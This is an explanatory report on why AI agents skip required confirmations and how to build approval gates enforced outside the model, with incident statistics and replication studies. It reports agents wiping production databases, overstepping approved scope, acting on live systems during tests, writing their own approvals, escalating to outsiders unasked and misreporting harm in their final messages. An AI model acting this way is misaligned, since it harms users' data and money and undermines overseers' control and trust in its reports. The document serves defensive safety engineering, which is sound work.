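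The separation also covers only databases that Replit manages. An app may be using another database instead, so Replit advises users to check whether the app's stored secrets contain a connection to one. Some older apps kept sharing databases because, under the previous system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the original and the copy wrote to the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, more than ten months after Lemkin's loss.

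Labels don't reliably show which environment an agent is in. In Replit's workspace, `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT` can be set to `production` while the workspace uses the development database, because the variable refers to Replit's platform, not the user's app. An agent that used this variable to decide whether to ask for confirmation would ask too often, which is harmless, but a label that wrongly reads "test" is far more dangerous because the agent could change a live account without asking.

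### A test that is connected to live systems

Test environments often have fewer safeguards because the people who run them believe nothing real is at stake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which that belief was wrong. In these evaluations, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a network of fictional companies. Anthropic told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and ran them without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public versions.

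The machines did have internet access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, and neither company knew the connection was open. In July 2026, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had acted on outside organisations' real systems. The earliest dated from April, so the error had gone unnoticed for about three months.

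Six of the 141,006 runs were affected, so a random check of 300 would have had about a 1.3% chance of including at least one of them. Checking the network connection would have been much quicker, and Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating all internet paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

No person approved actions in these evaluations, but the same error could defeat a confirmation safeguard. Suppose a team tests a payment agent in what it believes is a sandbox, with a script that approves every request. If somebody has put a live key in the sandbox's settings, the script is approving real payments. A tester who approves each payment personally would not catch the error, because the tester also believes that the money isn't real. The approval log would not reveal the error either, because it would show an approval for every payment.

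Anthropic's account offers limited support for relying on an agent to recognise a live system and ask before acting. One model concluded that it was in a simulation partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, although that date was correct. An older model recognised that the systems were real and carried on. The newest stopped when it realised they were real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic sees this as consistent with more advanced models responding better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Realistic details also do little to show a model that a target is live, since tests often include them on purpose.

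### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a team has avoided all these errors and gives its agent 300 opportunities to delete something, and the agent asks first every time. The agent probably doesn't delete things without asking very often, but the test doesn't show that it never does.

Let p be the probability that the agent misses a confirmation. If the trials are independent, the probability of 300 trials without a miss is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean record becomes as unlikely as 5%:

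(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an agent misses no confirmations in 300 test trials, the approximate upper bound on its miss rate is 1%. This comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials (3 ÷ 300 = 0.01). At a 1% miss rate, the agent would miss about 20 confirmations in 2,000 live actions that need approval.

The true rate may be far below the bound. This table gives the results for several possible rates:

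| True miss rate | Chance of a clean record in 300 trials | Expected misses in 2,000 live actions | Chance of at least one live miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2 | 86% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 0.2 | 18% |

An agent that misses one confirmation in 1,000 would pass the test about three times out of four, and would then probably miss at least one confirmation in live use. Whether that is acceptable depends on the action, because two unapproved deletions would be a nuisance if they were newsletters but could close a small company if they were databases. To lower the bound to one expected miss in 2,000 live actions, the team would need about 6,000 trials without a miss.

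The calculation also requires independent trials, and repeated runs of the same task may not be independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten tasks run 30 times each. In the extreme case, where an agent either always or never asks for confirmation on a given task, the team has only ten independent observations. The upper bound then rises to about 26%, because 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26. The bound for a real test probably falls between the two figures, so a team gains more from testing new tasks than from repeating old ones.

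The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose that 2% of the 2,000 live actions go through a route that the test environment didn't have, such as a forgotten token or an API without a confirmation step, and that the agent never asks on that route. It would then miss 0.02 × 2,000 = 40 confirmations, twice the bound of 20, even if it asked every time on all other routes. Running another 6,000 trials in the same test environment would not reveal any of these misses.

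## What incident records show about missing confirmation

A test cannot reveal a route that exists only on the live account, but reports of actual harm might. Several research groups have collected such reports and labelled what went wrong. None has a category for cases where the agent should have asked for confirmation and didn't, so an estimate has to rely on related categories, and the counts depend heavily on what each group collected.

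### What each collection counts as an incident

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, vendor disclosures and court records, and merged duplicates. Each record needs a source they could open and a quotation that supports the event. One curator settled the labels and a second person could see them while checking, so there is no independent measure of agreement. The researchers disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells agent security products.

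This registry includes attacks that researchers demonstrated on a product without hurting anyone. Kumar and colleagues count harm as realized only if a real party suffered a consequence, which is true of 184 of the 487 records (38%). Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 81 (24%) involved realized harm.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched 3,754 records in two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and kept 695 incidents in which a deployed agent caused a failure in dealing with people. They define "agent" broadly, and 453 of the incidents involved systems with little autonomy, many of them chatbots or voice assistants. Two researchers assigned each incident to one or more of 12 kinds of failure, and they agreed well on the fifth of the incidents that both labeled. The team also checked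 280 records the search had skipped and found that 23 qualified. At that rate, the search missed around 230 incidents.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, applied a much stricter rule. He counted only incidents that a developer, evaluator or public authority had reported first-hand, and in which an agent exceeded, or tried to exceed, the scope its operator had approved. Twenty-two incidents between January 2025 and September 2026 met both conditions.

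*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that collects reported incidents and rebuilds them in simulation. Language models searched the web and compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, which led to corrections in 76 of 253 records. The researchers kept 199 incidents in which an action chosen by the agent caused the harm, and 72 of these involved harm in real use. Models also labelled the causes, and an author agreed with the labels in a sample of 30. But when a model relabelled the 72 real-use incidents without seeing the original labels, it chose the same cause in 55.

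### Missing approval and exceeded authority

The ROGUE-AI category closest to missing confirmation is "unchecked authority", in which an agent takes a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require. This category accounts for 21 of the 72 cases of real harm (29%).

The count of 21 cases could be too high for missing confirmation alone, because the same category includes failures such as a payment agent without a spending cap. It could also be too low, because the labellers used the category only when no other cause fitted. An agent that deletes the wrong database without asking is labelled "wrong target", a category with another 23 cases. In seven more cases, the agent broke an explicit rule such as a code freeze.

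| Collection | Nearest category | Incidents | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Alam and colleagues | Unchecked authority | 21 of 72 | Missing limits and overly broad permissions |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Boundary violation | 261 of 695 | Any action or access beyond the request, including edits to a photo |
| | Insufficient control | 81 of 695 | Devices and chatbots that users could not redirect |
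| | No timely intervention | 60 of 695 | Actions too fast for anyone to stop |
| | Overextended authority | 44 of 695 | Access that outlived its purpose |
| | Failed stop or handoff | 42 of 695 | Chatbots that ignored objections |
| Bouke | Agent continued | 13 of 22 | Tests in which approval may never have been required |

The rows for the 695 incidents overlap, so adding them up would count some incidents more than once. Missing approval is one pattern within the "no timely intervention" category and has no separate count. Of the 60 incidents in that category, 54 involved high autonomy. In one example of missing approval, somebody tricked a financial company's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records by making the request sound like routine administration, and the export needed no approval. The category doesn't contain every missing approval. OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs for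 a journalist who had only asked where to find cheap ones, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues classed that as a boundary violation instead.

Their cases also include approval steps that existed but failed. An agent may skip the step, or the step may not cover the one operation that needed it. However, careful coding cannot correct errors in the underlying news stories. They most often cite Kiro, which they describe as having bypassed a two-person sign-off by inheriting an engineer's access, close to the press account that Amazon disputes. They also describe more than 200 emails in the Yue incident as irreversibly deleted, which her posts do not establish.

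### Agents that continued instead of stopping

In 13 of Bouke's 22 incidents, the source states that the agent continued without escalating to a person. Five sources don't mention whether the agent stopped. A second coder agreed with the first on 77% of the incidents, and Bouke then tightened the coding rule so that a source's silence no longer counted as evidence that the agent had continued.

The remaining four cases are more varied. In the first, Google's Gemini stopped each of its three intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. In the second, a research model from Anthropic stopped only after it had compromised an unrelated machine. In the third, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task with a command that didn't work because of a misconfiguration, then tried to give up seven more times. An agent that asks for approval through a broken channel would be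 in the same position. In the fourth, a Claude model in a test escalated to regulators and the media without its operator's authorisation.

Only that failed abort shows whether the agent had a way to stop. This matters because having a way to stop can change how an agent behaves. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. On one part of the benchmark, letting GPT-5 flag a task for a person reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%.

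Only one of the 22 incidents, the Replit deletion, happened in deployment, so 13 of 22 is not a rate for live agents. The other 21 happened in evaluations, internal tests and training, where a person may never have been available to approve anything.

### Why approval-gated agents look safer than they may be

Kumar and colleagues label how independently each agent acted, and the results appear to strongly favour confirmation. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, real harm occurred in 2 of the 25 involving approval-gated agents (8%) and 32 of the 59 involving fully autonomous ones (54%).

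Most of this gap comes from how the events became public. Of the 25 approval-gated records, 23 are research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, which almost never involve harm, whatever the type of agent. The other two are an attack in the wild and a failure without an attacker, and both caused harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry so that every group had the same mix of disclosure types, the harm rates were 41% for approval-gated agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. Even these adjusted figures depend on a handful of approval-gated cases.

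The label is also based on what happened in the event rather than what the product normally does. Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous because it issued several commands without approval for each. An agent that skipped a required confirmation would presumably be placed in one of the more autonomous groups too. The approval-gated group would then look safe partly because its failures were counted in other groups. The registry also can't be used to measure how often safeguards held or failed, since the sources for 390 of the 487 records contain no information about what happened to any control.

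### Replaying incidents with and without the blamed cause

An incident report may identify the wrong cause, so ROGUE-AI builds two offline versions of each incident, one with the reported hazard and a control without it. In the Replit replication, the agent is asked to fix a broken search feature during a code freeze. The project's own tests recreate a table in the production database in the hazard version, while in the control they use a temporary one. A program then inspects the database to determine whether harm occurred. Five current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions.

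Wang, Alam and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and report that 89% of the replications reproduced the harm, meaning that at least one session with some model ended in the reported harm. In the main runs, the five current models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 (53%). Older or weaker models reproduced it in another 23, and 16 more replications reproduced it only after changes such as allowing more turns or restoring a missing product detail. The current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and at most 1% of sessions without it.

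Of the 72 incidents with real harm, 62 had no attacker. In these, the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task, and the most common harm was data loss. In the 48 replications without an attacker, the five models caused harm in 20% to 31% of sessions. For incidents labelled as unchecked authority, the range was 29% to 44%.

Individual incidents vary widely around these averages. In repeated runs with GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, a cleanup script that reached the home directory caused harm in all 30 sessions. The Replit replication caused no harm in 60 sessions, and a version of the Yue incident caused none in 30. The Yue result doesn't contradict the mailbox reconstruction in which agents deleted messages after compaction. That reconstruction used a different model, and 30 sessions without harm are still compatible with a harm rate of up to about 11%.

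To learn why the models caused harm, the researchers changed one element at a time in the replications that each model had failed most often:

| Change | Sessions with harm, range across models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| A note that names the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note that names the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |
| The rule restated in the user's message | 67–80% |
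| A safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
| The safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

Restating the rule helped little, although constraint pinning had eliminated violations in Chen's experiments. The difference probably depends on whether the model identifies its next step as covered by the rule. A ban on outside email plainly covers emailing a contract to an outsider. But running a test suite doesn't look like deleting production data, so an agent told to ask before deleting has no obvious reason to ask.

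A model reviewed transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by two other models and found none in which the agent mentioned the hazard in its own text before acting. In 64 of them, the agent had already read tool output that showed the hazard. A confirmation rule can therefore be in place without the agent asking for confirmation. A gate that checks commands for dangerous words would also let a harmful `make test` through, because the command contains none.

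### Testing confirmation with a simulated user

Wang, Alam and colleagues also tested confirmation directly. In some replications, the agent needed approval for its actions from a simulated user, who approved only those requested in the task.

| Model | Harmful sessions with confirmation | Tasks finished with confirmation | Tasks finished with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0 of 27 | 7 of 27 (26%) | 94 of 234 (40%) |
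| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 of 27 | 17 of 27 (63%) | 143 of 250 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 27 | 21 of 27 (78%) | 154 of 234 (66%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 27 | 21 of 27 (78%) | 120 of 234 (51%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 of 27 | 22 of 27 (81%) | 134 of 234 (57%) |

This is the best evidence in any of the collections that confirmation prevents the kinds of harm people report, but it is limited. By the calculation used earlier for clean test records, 27 sessions without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of about 10%, or higher if repeated runs of one replication tend to have similar results. The two completion columns cover different replications, so they don't show that confirmation helps most models finish their work. GPT-5.6-luna may have a low completion rate because it kept waiting for an answer or because the user refused a necessary step.

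The simulated user is also a much better reviewer than most people, because it does not tire or forget what the task asked for. Most of Anthropic's testers, by contrast, approved a plainly dangerous command. In 63 of the 208 harmful sessions analysed step by step, removing the task's request for the harmful step, or the pressure in the task, at least halved the harm. A person who had written one of those tasks could well have approved the harmful step, even while remembering the task perfectly.

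In another test, a replication, a user approved an outside tool and its supplier later changed the tool's description. When the approval was tied to the tool's name, it still applied after the change, and harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions. When the approval was tied to a fingerprint of the description, which the software checked at every call, harm occurred in none of 16 sessions.

### Ten replications in shipped products

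Most replications used the researchers' own simple harness. To see whether real products behave differently, the researchers ran ten destructive-action replications in OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both products ran unattended with approval prompts skipped, so the test shows what the models do when a user has turned that safeguard off.

Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all of them replications of the same incident. The agent had to reorganise documents that existed on the computer only as empty placeholders, with the contents stored in Apple's iCloud. It copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. Neither product caused harm in its 27 sessions replicating the other nine incidents. In the Replit case, both models asked for permission because of the code freeze, which the researchers had placed in the product's standing instruction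 file. A written rule therefore worked without a gate, although three sessions per product are too few to rely on.

Approval prompts might not have prevented the placeholder deletion either. The placeholders passed the check the user had specified, so a person reviewing the proposed commands would probably have had no more reason to object than the model did. Wang, Alam and colleagues didn't run the products with prompts on, which would have settled this.

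### Why these records cannot give a failure rate

Estimating the probability of an unapproved effect, as defined earlier, on live accounts requires a count of unapproved live actions. Incident collections include only a small part of these, because an action has to cause harm and somebody has to notice and publish it. Noticing can be hard when the agent reports on its own work. In ROGUE-AI, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Publication also favours dramatic cases, so the loss of a company database is more likely to be reported than the deletion of a few newsletters.

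Incident records can't show how often harmful unapproved actions occur, because nobody knows how many live actions needed approval. If only one in 100 harmful unapproved actions becomes public, the 21 cases of unchecked authority would represent 2,100. That would be 0.21% of a million live actions that needed approval, or 0.00021% of a billion. ROGUE-AI's eligible incidents rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026, but this doesn't show that the rate rose, because the number of agents in use and the attention they receive may have grown faster.

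The number of deployments with working safeguards is also unknown, so the records can't show how much a safeguard helps. Suppose 10 of 100 harmful incidents involve agents with a confirmation step. Those agents cause harm as often as the rest if they make up 10% of all deployed agents, but only one-ninth as often if they make up 50%.

None of the collections has a category for the move from testing to production. Bouke records whether an incident happened in an evaluation, a training run, an internal test or deployment, but not whether the same agent had behaved differently at an earlier stage. The closest category is Wang, Zhu and colleagues' overextended authority, which covers permissions granted for one purpose and later used for another. Its 44 incidents include consumer cases such as a voice assistant that recorded more than its owner had agreed to.

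Better reporting could supply some of the missing information. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, maintains its own list of 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and it wants AI companies to track incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Bouke wants incident reports to state whether the agent had a way to stop or escalate and whether it used it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues want repositories to record whether an approval checkpoint existed. Neither proposal covers what the agent did in testing or which approval settings changed before it went live, so even reports that met both proposals would not measure the effect of moving to production.

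## Approval gates enforced outside the model

An enforced gate keeps working after a model loses an instruction because the check runs outside the model. The component that carries out deletions acts only if it finds a stored approval. It doesn't read the context window, so it makes no difference whether compaction dropped the rule or a sub-agent never received it. In one run of the mailbox reconstruction, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it. That statement would have had no effect on an enforced gate, which accepts approvals only from a store that the agent cannot write to.

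Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if the agent cannot produce the approval itself, even when an attacker controls the agent, and the approval covers only the action that then runs. They think most approvals in current products fail at least one of these tests. For example, an agent may be able to type "yes" into its own chat, and an approval that names only a tool or a session lets the action's details change afterwards.

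### How an approval covers one exact action

Software can tie an approval to one action with a digest, a short fingerprint of some content. SHA-256, a common method, turns any text into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same one. The lecture slides by UT Austin that analyse the Replit deletion set out an approval procedure based on digests. With some details from Kodathala and colleagues, it works as follows:

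1. The agent proposes an action, such as a call to the delete tool.
2. Software outside the model turns the proposal into a complete record, called an intent. It lists the operation, the account, the environment, every target and any preconditions.
3. The software writes the intent in a fixed format, so that the same content always produces the same text, and computes its digest.
4. It shows a person what the action will do, using the intent and not the agent's own description.
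5. If the person agrees, the software stores an approval containing the digest, the approver's identity, an expiry time and a random number that is valid for one use.
6. Just before acting, the executor recomputes the digest from the intent it is about to carry out. It stops if the digests differ, the approval has expired or the random number has already served its purpose. It also checks that the preconditions still hold.
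7. It carries out the intent and records what actually changed.

In the slides, an approval expires 15 minutes after the person gives it. A request can therefore wait overnight for an answer, but the executor can't act on an approval hours after it was given.

The software should look up the facts in step 2 itself. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) requires this of servers that check an agent's actions. The server must not treat the model's account of the risk, policy or route as authoritative, and must repeat the checks with current facts after an approval. In the PocketOS case, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If an approval screen had relied on the agent to name the environment, a person might have approved deleting a "staging" volume that held the production database.

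Payment law offers a precedent. European rules for remote payments require the authentication code to be linked to the amount and the payee, according to Kodathala and colleagues. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

### Forty messages in an inbox of 6,000

Suppose an agent proposes to move 40 old newsletters to the trash in a live inbox of 6,000 messages. The software looks up the 40 message IDs, writes them into the intent and shows the owner the senders, subjects and dates. The owner approves. Compaction then removes the instruction to ask first, and the agent decides to clear out the whole inbox.

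| What reaches the executor | What has changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 messages, five minutes after approval | Nothing | The messages go to the trash |
| The same 40 and one more | The list of IDs | Blocked |
| All 6,000 messages | The list of IDs | Blocked |
| The same 40, for permanent deletion | The operation | Blocked |
| The same 40, 20 minutes after approval | The approval has expired | Blocked |
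| The same 40 a second time | The approval has already served once | Blocked |

These checks don't depend on the agent's memory. The agent can issue the call for 6,000 messages, but the executor computes a digest of that list and finds no approval for it. The intent also includes the environment, so an approval from a test account cannot authorise the same action on a live one.

The intent has to list the messages by ID so that the approval covers a fixed set. If the owner instead approved a search such as "everything older than 15 February", the text and its digest would stay the same even if the results changed. A search that found 40 messages at the time of approval could find thousands after somebody imported an old archive.

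The agent can reach the remaining 5,960 messages by requesting 149 more approvals in batches of 40, and a tired owner might grant them all. The gate guarantees that someone is asked about each batch, but not that they consider it carefully before answering.

### Evidence that binding works

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway of this kind that shows the request on the user's phone, which signs the digest. They ran 27,108 scripted trials and 609 test cases from an existing benchmark. The gateway stopped every attempt to substitute a different action or reuse an approval, while approvals without a digest allowed every such attempt. They also used a security protocol checker to prove the gateway's main properties. The proofs depend on stated assumptions, and the stronger claim that the user saw the action holds only if the page displays the action accurately.

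Approvers were misled far less often when trusted software, rather than the agent, described the action. With a simulated approver who compared each request with the task, misleading requests succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the description and 3% when the software did. Fifteen language models acting as approvers caught 30% of harmful requests with the agent's descriptions and 98% with the software's. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

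No people took part in these tests, so the figures don't measure how often a human reviewer would notice a bad request. Confirming on a separate phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the same computer. With a simulated human approver, an agent that kept asking still got a harmful action through in 45 to 60% of cases.

The ROGUE-AI replication with the changed outside tool supports the same conclusion, since the harm disappeared when software tied the approval to a digest. Nobody has yet compared human approvers with and without digests on live accounts, so the case for using digests there is based on the design and these simulations.

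### Commands that hide what they will do

A digest fixes the text of a command but not always its effect. In July 2026, a sub-agent running GPT-5.6 Sol expanded the variable `$HOME` incorrectly and ran `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, on the user's home directory. If a person had approved a command containing `$HOME`, the digest would still have matched when the wrong files were deleted, because the shell, the program that runs typed commands, fills in the variable's value after approval.

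*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's provider deposit money to back specific promises, such as never deleting data without permission. Software records each tool call and approval, and the user receives a payment if the records show a broken promise. A promise can require approval of the exact shell command, but the paper concedes that the system cannot check what the command did.

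The same limit would apply to Yue's inbox, where the agent worked through terminal commands. Hua and colleagues say their system could have identified each unapproved deletion if the agent had used a dedicated delete tool, but could have flagged only an unapproved command if it used a shell. A digest-bound delete tool would have protected her inbox only if the agent could not reach the inbox through the shell.

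A developer can therefore give the agent narrow tools with explicit targets for destructive actions and leave the shell without the credentials to perform them. This is somewhat less flexible, because somebody has to build a tool for each such action. YoloFS, the file system that holds back an agent's changes for review, removes the need for these tools for local files by showing the user the effects after the command has run.

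Hua and colleagues also measured how the way a harness records permission affects the detection of violations. Across three benchmarks, their software detected violations in 451 of the 709 runs that contained them (63.6%). It missed many of the others because the user's consent existed only as ordinary conversation. In two of the benchmarks, they then changed the harness to record more of this information in a structured form, for example by adding a tool through which the agent requests permission. Detection rose from 18% to 60% of 274 runs on the customer-service benchmark, and to 79.8% across all three benchmarks. The false alarm rate barely changed, from 6.7% to 7.4%.

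These figures describe detection after an action has happened, and language models labeled the two benchmarks with the changed harness. But a gate needs the same information to prevent an action. If a user's consent exists only as a sentence in a chat, the software has to interpret that sentence before it can tell what the user allowed.

### Deciding which actions need approval

A gate applies only to actions that a person or software has classified as needing approval. AWS recommends using fixed rules for this classification, because untrusted material that the agent reads could mislead a language model reading the same material into classifying a risky action as harmless. AWS allows a model's classification as an additional input if a rule-based layer checks it. The rules can combine the action's type and target with signals such as an unusual time of day or a sudden rise in requests.

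The UT Austin slides sort actions by consequence and reversibility. Reading and reversible local edits go ahead automatically. A reversible change to something shared, such as a draft, triggers a notification. Sending an email or releasing software requires approval of the exact action. Permanent deletion requires two people or an emergency procedure, which requires stronger proof of identity and a review afterwards.

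Fixed rules also misclassify actions. If a classifier places 5% of deletions in a tier that needs no approval, persistence for deletions can't exceed 95%, even if the gate never fails. Placing harmless actions in a tier that needs approval adds pointless prompts, which lead to approval fatigue. Requiring approval for every unclassified tool limits the damage. Neither AWS nor UT Austin reports error rates for its tiers, so this part of the design rests on engineering judgement.

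AWS accepts standing approvals for routine work but sets limits on them:

- Each one should cover a specific command, pattern of parameters or resource.
- High-risk actions should be ineligible, or should require renewed confirmation at fixed intervals.
- An administrator should be able to inspect and revoke every standing approval.
- Nobody should approve all future actions of a type without restricting the parameters.

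The last rule would exclude the "never ask about Python" setting that some Claude Code users choose. In the inbox example, a standing approval might let the agent move up to 50 messages a day from one named newsletter to the trash. The owner wouldn't have to answer the same question repeatedly, and the approval wouldn't cover deleting a message from the bank.

The person who receives the request also has to understand it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes a checklist item for reviewers on whether a non-expert could understand what authority they are lending. AWS advises developers to store the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the relevant data and the possible consequences before notifying the reviewer, and to highlight the key factors. More context may not help if most of it comes from the agent, whose reasoning could be as misleading as its description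 of the action. A reviewer deciding on a deletion would probably learn more from the number of items, their names, the account and whether anyone can restore them than from a page of reasoning.

### Approval in current agent frameworks

Developers rarely build approval gates from scratch. Agent frameworks from OpenAI, Microsoft and LangChain can all pause a tool call until someone approves or rejects it, but they leave important decisions to the developer.

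| Framework | If nobody answers | After a restart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The run stays paused, and the application has to set any deadline | The application reloads the saved run, including "always approve" decisions |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | The tool doesn't run, because the agent's turn ended with a request for approval | In workflows, a saved checkpoint issues pending requests again |
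| LangChain's LangGraph | The run waits indefinitely | The run resumes from saved state and repeats the interrupted step from its beginning |

All three block the action by default while approval is pending. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run records a request instead of executing the tool, the application approves or rejects it, and the same run continues. Some automatic checks in OpenAI's toolkit apply only to the first agent in a chain or to the one that produces the final output, so OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

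In OpenAI's toolkit, approval requests from nested agents also appear on the main run. Without this, sub-agents can run tools without individual confirmation, as they did in Gemini CLI. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves a general version of the rule for its algorithm, which combines the approval requirements of all agents in a delegation chain with a logical "or". If any agent requires approval for an action, the whole chain does. The proof assumes that the software can identify every agent in the chain and runs the check before every action.

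Approval in a framework doesn't always come from a person. OpenAI lets developers write code that automatically approves some shell commands and file edits. Approval of a tool for the rest of a run also remains in effect after the application saves and reloads the run, so a choice made on Monday can still apply when the run resumes on Thursday.

Sample code can weaken an approval gate before testing begins. In one Python example in Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, a weather tool is set to `never_require`, with a comment saying that this keeps the sample short and that developers should use `always_require` in production. A developer who copies the example for a delete tool and overlooks the comment will have no gate. Microsoft's C# example requires approval, but its prompt shows only the function's name, although the arguments are available. If a developer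 adapted it for deleting email without adding the arguments, the inbox owner would be asked to approve the delete function without being shown which messages it would delete.

Microsoft is also planning an approval gate for people who build agents without writing code. A roadmap entry by Microsoft (2026) describes a switch in Copilot Studio that requires approval for a chosen tool, regardless of the agent's instructions. The feature was still in development in September 2026. It includes an option to approve a tool for the whole session, which would recreate the problem of standing approvals on a smaller scale.

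A framework's approval feature may not ensure that the action that runs is the one that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that executes agents. In four of the eight where they could measure this, something other than the approver could change the action after it was approved. None of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

### Restarts, timeouts and failing closed

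Most difficulties arise when an agent waits a long time for approval. LangChain's approval documentation recommends storing paused runs in memory for testing and in a database for production. A team that goes live with the test setting will presumably lose every pending request when the server restarts. Actions awaiting approval, such as deletions, won't happen, which is safe, but the agent's work will be lost and somebody may blame the approval step.

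When a run resumes after a pause, LangGraph repeats the interrupted step from its beginning. LangChain therefore warns developers not to put actions before the pause unless repeating them does no harm. For example, if a step sends a customer a refund notice and then asks for approval of the refund, the customer would receive one notice before anyone had approved the refund and another when the run resumed.

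A more serious error can cause a tool to run after a reviewer has rejected the call. LangChain lets developers set a condition for when a call needs approval, and checks it again when the run resumes. If the condition is no longer true, LangChain ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool. For example, a developer might require approval only outside office hours. The agent proposes a deletion at 7 pm, the reviewer rejects it at 9 am, and the tool deletes the data anyway because 9 am is within office hours. A quick test during office hours would not reveal the error. LangChain tells developers that the condition must return the same result for the same call, which rules out conditions based on the time.

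An approval gate fails closed if it blocks an action whenever the approval check cannot be completed. In *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the authorisation function returns a denial if the agent's identity is invalid or expired, or if the policy is unavailable. According to UT Austin's slides, an operator's absence must never count as permission. OpenAI similarly advises that in cybersecurity work the gate should fail closed if the review times out or the reviewer becomes unavailable.

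A developer who wraps code in error handling to make an agent more reliable could accidentally remove the approval gate. LangGraph pauses a run by raising an exception, a signal that normally interrupts the surrounding code. LangChain warns that if the developer's own code catches the exception, the framework never receives the signal to pause. The run could then continue to the deletion, depending on what the code does next.

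Developers also need to specify what happens if a reviewer doesn't respond in time. Cloudflare's example workflow for approving expenses waits up to seven days. With AWS Step Functions, a service for running multi-step jobs, a separate approval application holds the credentials and passes on the reviewer's decision. If time runs out, the developer can have the request sent to a second reviewer or a manager, or use a safe fallback, which AWS says is typically to block the action. In AWS's Bedrock Agents, the application that calls the agent must handle timeouts. AWS also warns that a session in its AgentCore service ends after 15 minutes if waiting for a reviewer blocks the health check.

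Almost all of the delay comes from waiting for people. The recording software that Hua and colleagues built adds less than 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or less than 80 if it also produces signed records for the user. One of their agents took 3.8 seconds per call. But a request sent at 6 pm may wait 15 hours for someone to arrive at work, and a gate that blocks urgent jobs every night gives the team a reason to remove it. The UT Austin slides suggest that a blocked action should return the reason, the current state and a proposed next action, which would let the reviewer decide quickly in the morning.

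The data may have changed during those 15 hours. LangChain advises developers to reread prices, stock and policies after a long pause, before the action runs. In the digest procedure, the precondition check does this. Suppose the intent required that none of the 40 newsletters have a star. If the owner has starred one in the meantime, the executor stops and prepares a new request for the other 39.

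### Limits that need no approval at all

Some protections work even if nobody sees an approval request. The strongest is a credential that doesn't permit the action, such as the Gmail permission that excludes permanent deletion. It fails if the agent can reach another credential that does permit the action, or can get the same result another way. For example, an agent that can't delete a customer record may still be able to overwrite every field in it.

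Separate credentials for testing and production protect against confusing the two environments. The UT Austin slides list them among the protections missing at Replit, where a single credential reached both databases. Production credentials also have to stay off the machine where a staging agent runs, because an agent that finds a production token has production access. The sample code in Microsoft's toolkit uses `DefaultAzureCredential`, which Microsoft considers practical for development but risky in production, partly because of unintended credential probing and fallback mechanisms. Microsoft recommends a specific credential for production instead.

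Requiring confirmation at the service protects every route into an account, including agents that the account holder connects later. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer never receives the instruction not to buy, which stays in the agent provider's systems, and it accepts the order because the agent holds a valid access token that the user may have authorised weeks earlier.

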